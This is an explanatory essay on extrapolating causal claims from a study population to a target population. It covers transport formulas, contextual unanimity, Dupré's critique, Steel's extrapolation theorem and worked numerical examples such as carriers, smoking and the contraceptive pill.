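# Extrapolating positive causal claims when effect sizes do not transfer

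## Carrying a causal claim from the place of study to the place of use

Toxicologists who want to know whether a substance causes cancer in people often begin with rats. They can dose one group, leave a similar group alone and count the tumours in both, which no ethics board would let them do with people. If the dosed rats develop more tumours, the toxicologists have learned that the substance causes cancer in those rats, at those doses, in that laboratory. They cannot tell from the experiment alone whether it causes cancer in people.

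The step from the rats to the people is an extrapolation, which is an inference from a causal claim established in one population to a causal claim about another. The study setting (some authors call it the "model") is the population and circumstances in which researchers tested the claim, and the target is the population and circumstances they want to draw a conclusion about. Medicine and public policy routinely depend on such steps. Besides the question about rats and humans, Weinberger (2015) asks in *Causal Inference Across Populations* whether a cancer drug that helped the people in a study will help cancer patients at large, and whether a policy that reduced poverty in one city will do so elsewhere.

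The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1957 separated two questions about any experiment. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular instance. External validity concerns the populations and settings to which the effect generalises, so a causal claim has external validity when it also holds in the other settings of interest. "Extrapolation" and "external validity" concern the same problem, but Reiss (2018) points out in *Against external validity* that the first term refers to an inference and the second to a property of the claim inferred.

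Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, distinguish generalizability, which concerns inferences from a sample to the population it came from, from transportability, which concerns inferences to a different population. Extending a result from a few hundred laboratory rats to all rats of that strain is a question of generalizability. Extending it to people is a question of transportability, and is usually harder. Social scientists seem to give neither much attention. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles from 12 journals and found that roughly 65% mentioned external validity directly or indirectly, but very few discussed it in a dedicated passage.

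A faultless experiment in one place can still mislead people about what will happen in another. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a hypothetical research group that wants more people to turn up for jury service. The group randomises reminder postcards in Riverside County, California: half the recipients get a plain reminder, and half get a warning that failure to appear could bring a fine or prison. The warning raises turnout by 10%. The group recommends the warning to courts in general, then repeats the identical trial in a richer neighbouring county and finds no effect. The claim "Enforcement messages cause juror turnout" was true in Riverside, but the group had stated it without limiting it to that county.

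### An example with carriers

The invented researchers conclude that affluence suppresses the effect of the warning. If they are right, affluence is an effect modifier, a feature of people or circumstances on which the size or direction of an effect depends. Size is how much the cause changes the outcome, on a stated scale, and direction is whether the cause raises or lowers it. Effect modifiers are common. For example, striking a match lights it if there is oxygen in the room and the tip is dry. Similarly, whether a compound is toxic depends on the digestive system of the animal that swallows it. Reiss observes that because digestive systems differ among species, a compound that is toxic to one species may not be toxic to humans.

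Numbers make it easier to see what a modifier does to an average. Suppose that 10% of people develop some disease if they never meet a certain chemical, and that some people carry an inherited trait which makes them sensitive to it. Exposure raises the risk to 30% in carriers and to 15% in everyone else, so the effect is 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second. The average effect in a population is the average of the effects in its groups, weighted by their shares. In a study setting where 80% of people are carriers it comes to

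0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points,

and in a target where 10% are carriers it comes to

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 points.

A regulator who applied the study's 17 points to the target would overstate the harm by a factor of more than two and a half, but would still be right that the chemical does harm there. That claim holds for any mixture of the two groups, as long as both respond as described, because an average of two positive numbers is positive.

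Suppose instead that exposure lowers the risk in non-carriers by 5 points, from 10% to 5%, while its effect on carriers stays the same. The chemical is then harmful on average in the study setting, where it raises risk by 15 points, and protective on average in the target, where it lowers risk by 2.5 points. This happens even though carriers respond identically in both places, and so do non-carriers.

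| Share of carriers | Average effect if exposure adds 5 points in non-carriers | Average effect if exposure removes 5 points in non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (study setting) | +17 | +15 |
| 20% | +8 | 0 |
| 10% (target) | +6.5 | −2.5 |

The direction of the average effect reverses when the share of carriers falls below 20%. At exactly 20% the two effects cancel, and a trial there would find no average effect even though the chemical changes the risk of every person exposed to it. Weinberger also notes that a cause can affect members of a population in opposite ways and leave the average effect at zero.

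The second version cannot be detected from the study's overall result. An average effect of plus 15 points in a population with 80% carriers could come from effects of plus 20 in carriers and minus 5 in non-carriers, or from plus 17.5 and plus 5. In the target population, the first pair gives an average of minus 2.5 and the second gives plus 6.25. Researchers can tell the two apart in the study setting only by breaking the results down by the trait, which they can do only if someone thought to record it.

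### Recomputing the average for the target

Where researchers have the breakdown, they can do better than carry the old average across. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the conditions under which experimental results from one population yield an effect in another where no experiment is possible. Their opening example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York City, where people are on average older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the result for New York follows from what they call a transport formula:

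$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

*P* and *P*\* are probabilities in the study setting and the target, respectively; *y* is the outcome, and *z* is the group a person belongs to (an age band in their example, carrier or non-carrier in the one above). The expression *do(x)* means that somebody set the exposure to *x*, as an experimenter does, rather than merely recording who happened to be exposed. The formula multiplies each group's risk in the experiment by that group's share of the target, then adds the results.

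For the second version of the carrier example, the risk under exposure in the target is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Without exposure, the risk is 10% in both groups and so 10% overall. The difference is −2.5 percentage points, as found above. The formula therefore gives both the size and the direction of the effect in the target, even when the direction is opposite to the one found in the study.

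Demographers have reweighted rates in this way for about a century, under the name of standardization. Pearl and Bareinboim focus on when it is justified. The simpler requirements are that the study reports results separately for each group, that every group in the target was also in the study, and that the size of each group in the target is known. A census or survey can supply the group sizes without any experiment. A harder requirement to meet is that members of the same group respond alike in both places. This means that everything else that might modify the effect, measured or not, must either be the same in both places or differ only in ways that do not change the effect within each group.

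That claim can fail even for a variable that seems sensible to group by. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency is correlated with age but does not itself affect exposure or outcome. If New Yorkers are no older but become proficient younger, the difference in proficiency is irrelevant and the Los Angeles result carries over without adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, the unadjusted result is wrong, since age may well affect how people respond. Data on exposure, outcome and proficiency are consistent with both explanations, so choosing the right calculation requires causal knowledge of why the cities differ.

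In the carrier example, using a stand-in for the trait can give the wrong sign. Suppose researchers cannot test for the trait, so they record a blood marker instead, and 90% of people with the marker are carriers in the study setting but only 10% are in the target. With the second version's effects, exposure raises the risk of people with the marker by 17.5 points in the study setting (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5) and lowers it by 2.5 points in the target (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5). Reweighting by the marker would apply the 17.5-point increase to people with the marker in the target, even though exposure lowers their risk.

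The simple formula also assumes that exposure doesn't move people between groups. This holds for groups defined by age. But a drug that changes cholesterol moves people between groups defined by cholesterol level, so the shares counted before treatment are the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula for a case like this, but it requires further assumptions.

Extrapolating from rats to people is harder than extrapolating from one city to another. If species is the grouping variable, every member of the target belongs to a group that the study never tested, so there is no measured effect to put into the formula. Researchers would need a feature found in both species, perhaps the activity of a liver enzyme, that accounts for the whole difference in response. The feature and the exposure would also have to be the same in both species. Weinberger doubts that researchers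 can assume this even for something as familiar as obesity, which may not be the same variable in a rat as in a human. They cannot assume it for the treatment either, since a drug may have different effects when injected than when swallowed. The underlying difficulty is what he calls the problem of unknown unknowns: researchers cannot be sure that they have measured every background factor that matters, or say how the ones they missed would alter the effect.

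### Size, direction and the extrapolator's circle

One response to these demands is to draw a weaker conclusion about the target. Weinberger distinguishes quantitative extrapolation, which concerns the size of the effect in the target, from qualitative extrapolation, which concerns whether the causal relationship is present there at all and whether the cause promotes or inhibits the outcome. For example, "exposure raises the risk by 17 points in the target" is quantitative, while "exposure raises the risk in the target" is qualitative. In the first version of the carrier example, carrying over the study's result fails as a quantitative extrapolation but succeeds as a qualitative one. In the second version, it fails as both.

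The qualitative claim may be no easier to justify from evidence gathered elsewhere than the quantitative claim, even though it is weaker. It is weaker because knowing that the effect in the target is plus 6.5 points is enough to know that it is positive, but not the reverse. The regulator in the first version was right about direction because non-carriers respond positively, which a regulator could not have known from the study's average alone.

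Knowing this raises a puzzle that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, named the extrapolator's circle. To extrapolate, a researcher needs grounds for thinking that the study setting and the target are alike in the respects that matter, and getting those grounds takes knowledge of the target. If that knowledge is the same causal knowledge that was missing, the extrapolation is either unjustified or unnecessary. For example, a researcher who has exposed non-carriers in the target to the chemical and observed the results has good grounds for saying that they respond like the non-carriers in the study, but no longer needs the study.

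The circle is hard to avoid because of the reasons researchers have for using a study setting. Reiss remarks that they go to animals or laboratories because these are cheaper, easier to manipulate or ethically less troublesome than the systems they care about, and a setting with those advantages will normally differ from the target in important ways. He adds that the target can usually be studied directly to some extent. Epidemiologists can observe people who are exposed to chemicals at work and at home, for example, but nobody can run the rat experiment on them. Any way out of the circle has to rely on this sort of partial knowledge.

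The transport formula is a way out in one sense, because it requires a survey of the target where one might have expected to need an experiment. Weinberger credits Pearl and Bareinboim with breaking the circle for this reason, but he also notes that their method derives what follows from assumptions about how two populations differ, without showing how to justify those assumptions. Justifying them may be possible for two cities and a trait that biologists understand well, but often won't be for a new chemical with only rat data.

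Philosophers disagree about what can still be inferred when effect sizes do not transfer. Steel holds that the direction of an effect can be the same in the study setting and the target even when the two differ too much for any estimate of its size to carry over. Weinberger objects that direction is no easier to transfer, because nobody can know that an effect is still positive in the target without knowing something about how far it might have fallen. Reiss would have researchers start with a hypothesis about the target itself and then ask what evidence, from study settings or anywhere else, would support it.

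## What a claim of positive causal relevance says

Steel's proposal concerns claims of positive causal relevance, which are claims that a cause raises an outcome in some population by an unspecified amount. "Smoking causes lung cancer" seems to be such a claim. But smoking affects people differently, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whose risk it has to raise for the claim to be true. Their answers matter for extrapolation because they differ in what a true claim about the study setting implies about the target, and in how researchers could find out that the claim is true.

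### Raising the outcome on average

On one reading, a cause is positively relevant to an outcome in a population if its average effect there is positive. Researchers can establish this without knowing what the effect modifiers are. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, supposes that exercising for more than 30 minutes a day lowers the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points in people with a family history of it and by 10 points in everyone else. A random sample will contain about the same share of each group as the population does, so researchers can measure the average reduction without knowing who has a family history. They still have to rule out confounding, where something other than exercise, such as income, makes the people who exercise differ in risk from the people who don't.

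A positive average effect in the study setting implies very little about the target, because a different mix of people can reverse it, as in the carrier example. Weinberger points out that a cause with a positive average effect must have a positive effect in at least some subpopulation. But the average does not identify that subpopulation, and the target may contain none of its members.

### Raising it in every context

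Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, proposed a much more demanding reading. On her account, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is otherwise causally homogeneous with respect to E, a requirement philosophers call contextual unanimity. A causally homogeneous situation, or background context, fixes all the other causes of E. For lung cancer, one context would be people who exercise, have never worked with asbestos and have no inherited susceptibility, if those were the only other causal factors.

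The contexts leave out the steps by which C itself produces E. Hitchcock (1993) explains why in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, using a case in which smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing pollutants in the lungs. Researchers who compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally polluted would find no difference in cancer rates, and would wrongly conclude that smoking was harmless.

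Cartwright looks inside contexts because overall frequencies can mislead. Suppose smoking raises the risk of heart disease from 2% to 4% in people who exercise, and from 20% to 25% in people who don't. Suppose also that 90% of smokers exercise but only 10% of non-smokers do. Then 6.1% of smokers get heart disease (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 25), against 18.2% of non-smokers (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20). Smoking looks protective in the population as a whole even though it harms exercisers and non-exercisers alike. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association found in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

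Sometimes a cause really does fail to raise the probability of its effect in a context. An acid poison can kill, and so can an alkali poison, but someone who swallows both may survive. Cartwright states separate causal truths for such cases: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not.

If unanimity holds, the mix of people in the target cannot reverse the direction of the effect, just as it could not in the first version of the carrier example. Cartwright likewise concludes that if X causes G in her sense, introducing X is an effective strategy for bringing about G in any situation.

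This would solve the problem of extrapolating direction only if researchers could establish unanimity in the target's contexts, since "every context" includes them. Studies of laboratory rats establish unanimity only for the contexts that occur among those rats, and a human liver may belong to a context that no rat was ever in. To assert unanimity for that context as well, researchers would need to know how the substance acts in people, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

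A weaker version, which Hitchcock credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in some contexts and lower it in none. If the claim covers every context in the target, the average effect there cannot be negative, but it can be zero, because everyone in the target might belong to a context in which the cause makes no difference.

### Dupré's rare gene

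In 1984 the philosopher John Dupré objected that unanimity makes obviously true causal claims false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* sets out his example: a very rare gene lowers the chance of lung cancer in people who have it and smoke. Suppose that smoking adds 15 points of risk in 99.9% of people and removes 5 points in the remaining 0.1%, who have the gene. The average effect is

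0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 5 = 14.98 points.

The gene changes the average by only two hundredths of a point, but smoking lowers the risk in one context, so unanimity fails and "smoking causes lung cancer" is false. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, adds that we have no evidence to exclude such a minority, so on this view we have no reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer. If only contexts that actually occur count, the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could turn the claim from true to false.

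Dupré also doubts that anyone could check unanimity. If an effect depends on *n* factors, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ contexts. He thinks it likely that as many as 31 factors affect the probability of a heart attack, which would give about 2.1 billion contexts, a number he compares with the size of the human population. The average context would then contain about one person, and many would contain nobody.

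His alternative is to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect in a fair sample, meaning one that accurately represents how the relevant properties are distributed in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the condition as

$$\sum_B P(E \mid C, B)\,P(B) > \sum_B P(E \mid \neg C, B)\,P(B)$$

where *B* ranges over the background contexts and ¬*C* means that the cause is absent. This is the average-effect reading again, with each context weighted by how common it is.

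For Dupré, the best evidence for such a claim would come from a controlled experiment in which researchers took a large random sample of infants, divided it in two and forced one half to smoke for life. Since researchers may not do this, they have to assemble samples of smokers and non-smokers in which the other known causes are as common as they are in the general population. He prefers this to adjusting the non-smokers to match the smokers, because we want to know what smoking does in the actual population.

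Ellery Eells, in *Probabilistic Causality* (1987), had defended unanimity against the original objection. Dupré reports his main reply, which is that a causal claim relates a cause and an effect to a particular population. Eells sorts causes into four kinds, and in Dupré's example smoking is of a different kind depending on the population:

| Kind of cause | What it does to the probability of the effect | Where smoking is of this kind |
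|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises it in every context | Among people without the gene |
| Negative | Lowers it in every context | Among people with the gene |
| Mixed | Acts differently in different contexts | In the whole population |
| Neutral | Changes it in no context | Nowhere in the example |

Eells, who called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", also argued that the fair-sample proposal has an absurd consequence. If smoking prevented heart attacks in people who exercise and caused them in people who don't, whether it caused heart attacks in the population would depend on how many people exercised. Dupré accepts this consequence but doesn't find it absurd. Our biochemistry affects what smoking does to us, and he sees no reason why our exercise habits shouldn't too. In his view, learning that smoking has the opposite effect in some subpopulation adds to the claim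 about the whole population without refuting it. He also objects that, on Eells's account, nobody can say which population a causal claim applies to until they have found every relevant factor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two disagree about how to use the word "cause", since they agree about which factors make a difference and where. That seems right about the metaphysics, but how the word is used affects extrapolation. A controlled experiment can show that smoking is a cause in Dupré's sense, but he acknowledges that it gives reliable evidence only about the population the samples came from. Unanimity would justify a conclusion about any target made up of the same contexts, but an experiment that measures only averages cannot establish unanimity.

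Researchers often don't need unanimity to extrapolate the direction of an average effect. In the example, smoking stays harmful on average as long as fewer than 75% of the target population have the gene, because at 75% the harm to people without it (0.25 × 15) equals the benefit to people with it (0.75 × 5). More generally, if a cause adds *a* points in some people and removes *b* points in the rest, the average effect is positive whenever the rest make up less than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the population. To extrapolate the direction from a population in which 0.1% have the gene, a researcher would only need to be confident that the gene is not hundreds of times more common in the target, and that smoking affects each group there as it does in the study setting.

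Another objection to unanimity, raised by Twardy and Korb (2004) in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, is that it leaves causation with "only direction but not strength". A treatment that raises the probability of survival by 300% in one category of cancer patient and by 5% in another would count as the same sort of cause for both. Twardy and Korb would state causal claims only for contexts so uniform that no further factor could change the probability of the effect. They thus adopt a requirement of uniform strength, which Dupré had said a consistent defender of unanimity ought to impose, though he thought it would make the view even less plausible.

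They also give a practical reason. Outside microphysics, they argue, researchers are no closer to finding all the factors that could reverse an effect than to finding all the factors that could change its size. We can say that smoking causes cancer even though no one has ruled out circumstances in which it is neutral or protective.

### Capacities

Contextual unanimity and the fair-sample proposal both define a cause by the difference it makes to the probability of the outcome. Cartwright came to think that a cause may also have a capacity, a power to produce an effect that it carries from one situation to another, whether or not the effect shows in the overall result. *Reply to Ellery Eells* (Cartwright, 1988) discusses a version of a well-known example in which contraceptive pills both cause and prevent thrombosis and leave its probability unchanged. The pills produce a chemical in the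 blood that promotes clotting, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is a risk factor for thrombosis.

Suppose that in a trial the chemical in birth control pills causes three extra cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women, and that the pregnancies the pills prevent would also have caused three. The trial finds no overall effect. In a target population where the women would otherwise use another reliable contraceptive, the pills prevent hardly any pregnancies, so they add close to three cases per 10,000. In a target population where women not on the pill become pregnant twice as often as in the trial, the pills prevent six cases and cause three, so thrombosis becomes rarer.

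Splitting the population into finer groups would remove the conflict in the gene example but not here, because both processes can operate in the same woman. Dupré regards such cases as another reason to accept averages, because someone who refuses to average cannot say what a cause does if it has opposite effects even in a perfectly uniform population. Steel's consonance condition is meant to exclude such conflicts between paths.

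A claim about a capacity may well carry over to more targets than a claim about a result. "The pill can cause thrombosis through its effect on the blood" is true in the study and in both targets, but a doctor in either target can't infer from it whether prescribing the pill will raise or lower the number of cases of thrombosis.

### More than two doses

So far each cause has been either present or absent, but many causes come in amounts. For these, Steel distinguishes two meanings of positive causal relevance, as Russo (2009) reports in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book. On the comparative reading, raising the cause from some baseline to any value within a stated interval makes the outcome higher than it is at the baseline. On the monotonic reading, the outcome keeps rising as the cause rises throughout the interval.

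Here is an invented dose-response curve that satisfies the comparative reading and not the monotonic one:

| Units of a chemical per day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of disease | 10% | 18% | 30% | 24% | 16% |

Every dose carries a higher risk than no dose, so the chemical is positively relevant on the comparative reading, with zero as the baseline. It isn't positively relevant on the monotonic reading, because the risk falls after two units. If the same curve holds in a target where people take in four units a day, a regulator who removes the chemical lowers their risk from 16% to 10%, but one who can only halve their exposure raises it to 30%. The comparative claim is true in the target and supports a ban, but not a partial reduction. A monotonic claim, if it were true, would support both.

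Some work in epidemiology, such as VanderWeele and Robins's *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, uses "monotonic" in a stronger sense than Steel does. In that work, an exposure has a positive monotonic effect if raising it never lowers the outcome for any individual. Steel's monotonic reading can hold for a population's average even when some members respond in the opposite direction.

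Hitchcock shows that the direction of an effect can also depend on what researchers compare a dose with. In his example, 20% of patients recover on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose of a drug and 90% on a strong dose. A moderate dose helps compared with a placebo. But if "no moderate dose" means an even chance of getting the placebo or the strong dose, the recovery rate without it is 55%, and a moderate dose appears to prevent recovery. It appears to help only if patients get the placebo more than two and a half times as often as the strong dose. Hitchcock remarks that it would be odd if whether the drug works depended on how often doctors prescribe placebos.

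In his second set of numbers, 20% of patients on the placebo survive the trial without serious medical problems, compared with 30% on the moderate dose and 10% on the strong dose. "Taking the drug" raises the chance of this outcome if more than half of those who take it get the moderate dose, and lowers it if fewer than half do. A study in which most patients got the moderate dose could therefore find a benefit even though the drug does harm in a target population where most get the strong dose. This could happen even if patients in both places respond identically to each dose. Specifying which doses the claim compares avoids this problem.

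Some effects have no direction even after the doses are specified. In his dissertation, Weinberger points out that a treatment that changes the distribution of an outcome but not its expected value is neither positively nor negatively relevant on Steel's definitions, though it is obviously relevant. An example would be a fertiliser that changed the yields of two fields from 10 and 10 to 5 and 15. Russo notes that philosophers have written a lot about average effects but very little about interventions on an outcome's variance.

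### Causation without a direction

All these difficulties come from trying to say what direction a cause must have to count as a cause. Weinberger argues that it need not have one. In the causal graphs that Pearl and others developed, an arrow from X to Y means roughly that changing X would change the probability of Y under some set of background factors. The change can be an increase or a decrease of any size. The arrow can even be correct in a population where the average effect is zero because the effects in its subgroups cancel out.

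Weinberger thinks earlier philosophers put so much work into defining positive relevance because they lacked an adequate theory of confounding. In everyday use, a confounder is a rival explanation for an effect that somebody already expects to be positive. For example, critics of a study on college degrees and income may say that family wealth explains why graduates earn more. In the graphical theory, a confounder is anything that biases the measurement of an effect, whatever the effect turns out to be. Researchers can work out from the arrows alone which variables to adjust for, then calculate the effect from the data and see whether it is positive, negative or zero.

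Without such a theory, Weinberger argues, philosophers confused the problem of confounding with the problem of effects that vary between individuals or contexts. Eells defended unanimity partly because checking every context controls for other factors that might produce a spurious correlation. But randomising deals with confounding even if the treatment helps some people and harms others, and that variation does not make the measured average effect less accurate.

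He concedes that in everyday speech "C causes E" implies that C promotes E, so someone who says that smoking causes cancer has made a claim about direction. But he holds that the direction of the effect is a further, quantitative fact about a given population, beyond the fact that C makes a difference to E.

Weinberger distinguishes two ways in which the relationship between a cause and its effect can be stable. It can stay the same when somebody intervenes on the cause, or when background factors change. He argues that only stability under intervention is fundamental to how causes and probabilities are related, and that relationships that hold across many backgrounds are no more causal than those that hold in few. But extrapolation depends on stability across backgrounds. If he is right, showing that X causes Y in the study setting, and even that the target's causal graph has the same arrow,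 does not yet give any reason to expect the effect to have the same direction in the target.

### Which scale

Whether the size of an effect transfers depends partly on how researchers measure it. A risk that rises from 10% to 20% doubles, as does one that rises from 1% to 2%, but the first increase is ten times as large in percentage points. Medical studies often use the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome with the cause divided by the odds without it. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

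| Change in risk | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 1% to 11% | 10 points | 11 | 12.2 |

If the study setting is in the top row and the target is in the middle row, the risk ratio carries over exactly but the risk difference does not. The reverse is true if the target is in the bottom row. Some effect sizes cannot transfer at all. For example, no cause can double the risk where 60% of people get the disease anyway, because a risk cannot exceed 100%.

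All three measures give the same direction of effect when both risks are strictly between 0 and 100%. If the risk is higher with the cause than without it, the difference is above zero and both ratios are above one. This agreement is one advantage of claiming only direction for a yes-or-no outcome.

If analysts average risk ratios from different groups, the average can differ in direction from the change in overall risk. Suppose a treatment lowers a risk from 50% to 40% in one group and raises it from 1% to 2% in another of equal size. The overall risk falls from 25.5% to 21%. But the risk ratios in the two groups are 0.8 and 2, and their average of 1.4 looks like an increase.

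For outcomes such as income, the direction of an average effect can depend on the scale, even when there is no disagreement about what happened to each person. If two people each earn 10 (in thousands a year) and a policy leaves one with 1 and the other with 25, mean income rises from 10 to 13. Economists often work with logarithms of income, which treat equal percentage changes alike, and the mean logarithm (to base 10) falls from 1 to about 0.7.

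This kind of reversal can happen only if some people gain and others lose. If nobody's income falls and somebody's rises, the average rises on every scale that gives higher incomes higher numbers. When there are both gains and losses, the mean logarithm of income reported in a study can move in the opposite direction from the total income a finance ministry cares about, even if the policy has identical effects in the study setting and the target.

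## Steel's argument that direction can transfer when size does not

Rats and people differ in many ways that could change how they respond to a chemical. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks claimed in 1995 that any causally relevant difference between an animal and a human blocks the inference from one to the other. *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter that defends a similar view, argues that until people are tested, nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists. It does not claim that findings in animals always differ from findings in people.

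Steel replies in *Across the Boundaries* that the more specific a claim is, the more closely the study setting and the target have to match. To extrapolate "exposure raises the risk", a researcher only has to rule out differences that would make the effect zero or negative, rather than every difference that would change its size, as "exposure raises the risk by 17 points" would require. Steel supports this with a theorem about when an average effect is positive and a method for finding out whether a mechanism seen in the study setting is also present in the target.

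### Simple induction

The easiest way to extrapolate is to assume that a causal relationship found in the study setting also holds in the target, unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Researchers who use it need some standard of relatedness, such as evolutionary kinship or having the same type of economic system. Steel accepts that simple induction is sometimes useful but rejects it as a general method.

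One problem with simple induction is that related populations often respond differently. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by certain moulds, causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant to it. Rats and mice are equally closely related to us, so simple induction would lead us to expect cancer in people if we started from rats but not if we started from mice. A toxicologist who knows both results has reason to expect differences between species, and simple induction gives no guidance on how to proceed.

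Trott points out another odd consequence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. If researchers may extrapolate whenever they know of no relevant difference between two populations, then knowing less about the populations lets them extrapolate more.

According to *How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳 2015), Steel thinks Cartwright's approach to extrapolation is only simple induction.

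### Disruption and consonance

Steel represents a mechanism as a path of arrows in a causal diagram, leading from the cause through intermediate steps to the effect, and several paths can connect the same cause and effect. Suppose an enzyme converts a chemical into a more reactive substance that causes liver disease. In people who lack the enzyme, this path is blocked, so exposure to the chemical doesn't affect their risk of the disease unless the chemical also causes it another way, such as by inflaming tissue directly.

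The disruption principle generalises this. Suppose that a cause raises an outcome in a population, but makes no difference to it in some part of that population. According to the principle, something in that part must be blocking every path from the cause to the outcome. Steel calls whatever blocks them a disrupting factor.

The word "every" matters in practice. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, describes how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which evaluates possible carcinogens, twice changed its rating of a phthalate called DEHP. By 1982, researchers had established that DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000, IARC lowered its rating for humans because new evidence suggested that the liver tumours in rats and mice came from a mechanism not relevant to people. By 2011, there was evidence of other pathways, some relevant to people, and IARC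 raised the rating again.

The principle fails if two paths have opposite effects that cancel exactly, because the cause then makes no overall difference even though neither path is blocked. Causal modellers usually assume that exact cancellation does not happen, and they call this assumption faithfulness. Weinberger remarks that faithfulness is clearly not true in every case but may be reasonable as a rule that evidence can overturn.

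Opposing paths that don't cancel exactly are a bigger threat to extrapolation, because the stronger path in the study setting may be the weaker one in the target. Steel therefore adds the condition of consonance. Russo quotes his definition: "different combinations of mechanisms do not exert conflicting positive and negative influences". He refers to combinations because people differ in which paths are open. Some may have only the enzyme path, some only the inflammation path, and some both. Positive consonance requires the cause to raise the outcome in each of these groups that actually occurs. One path may lower the outcome, as long as it always occurs with another that outweighs it.

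### The extrapolation theorem

The theorem applies when C raises E through every mechanism, and every combination of mechanisms, that actually occurs in a population. In that case, C raises E on average in the population if and only if some members have at least one undisrupted mechanism from C to E.

In the simplest case the proof is obvious: if exposure lowers nobody's risk and raises some people's, the average goes up. For the general case, sort the members of the population by which mechanisms are open in them. Put everyone whose mechanisms are all blocked into group 0, and give each combination of open mechanisms its own group, numbered 1 to *n*. If *w* is a group's share of the population and *d* is the average effect within it, then

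$$\text{average effect} = w_0 d_0 + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_n d_n$$

Exposure makes no difference in group 0, so *d*₀ is zero. By consonance, all the other *d*'s are above zero. No term in the sum can be negative, and the term for any group from 1 to *n* is positive if that group has members. So the average is positive if anyone belongs to groups 1 to *n*, and zero if everyone belongs to group 0.

Steel's argument improves on Skyrms's weaker version of contextual unanimity, which allows the average effect in the target to be zero. Steel rules this out by requiring that some members of the target have an undisrupted mechanism.

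The theorem requires consonance in the target population but not in the study population. The proof uses only facts about the population whose average is in question, and Weinberger accordingly states the theorem for a single population. Russo instead assumes consonance in the rats and draws a conclusion about humans. Read literally, that version is false, because a path that is absent or weak in the rats might be strong enough in humans to reverse the effect. Researchers use the study to learn what the mechanisms are and the direction of their effects.

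The conclusion may be worth very little in practice. Suppose that 90% of the study population have an undisrupted mechanism, that only 1% of the target do, and that exposure adds 20 points of risk to anyone who has it. The average effect is

0.9 × 20 = 18 points

in the study setting and

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points

in the target. The direction has transferred even though the effect is 90 times smaller. If the risk without exposure is 10%, a trial in the target would have to detect a rise from 10% to 10.2%. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level) that would take roughly 350,000 people in each arm. The theorem can therefore support a true conclusion that nobody could afford to check by experiment, but it cannot distinguish an effect of 18 points from one of 0.2.

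### Why consonance matters: the contraceptive pill

The standard example of opposing paths is the contraceptive pill and thrombosis, which Weinberger traces to a 1976 paper by Germund Hesslow. Suppose that the chemical the pill produces in the blood adds 3 cases per 10,000 women, that pregnancy causes 10 cases per 10,000 pregnant women, and that the pill prevents every pregnancy. If *p* is the probability that a woman would become pregnant without the pill, the net effect per 10,000 women is

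3 − 10*p*.

| Probability of pregnancy without the pill | Cases added through the blood | Cases prevented through pregnancy | Net effect per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

A trial among women with a pregnancy probability of 0.1 would find that the pill causes thrombosis. In a target population where the probability is 0.5, the pill prevents thrombosis. Researchers who compared the two populations path by path would find that the same chemical acts on the blood in the same way in both, and that pregnancy carries the same risk. The overall effect changes direction even though both mechanisms transfer.

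The first row shows why consonance in the study setting is not enough. If the trial enrols only women who cannot become pregnant, the pill acts on thrombosis through only one path, so consonance holds trivially. The trial finds an increase of 3 per 10,000, but the effect in the target is a decrease of 2 per 10,000.

The example also shows why Steel has to consider every combination of mechanisms. Suppose that the probability of pregnancy is 0.1 throughout the target, but that 70% of the women have a gene that stops the chemical from promoting clotting. The pill adds 2 cases per 10,000 in women without the gene, and prevents 1 per 10,000 in women with it. The average is

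0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1.

Both mechanisms work in some of these women, and the pill harms them, but in the others only the harmful mechanism is blocked, which is enough to reverse the average effect.

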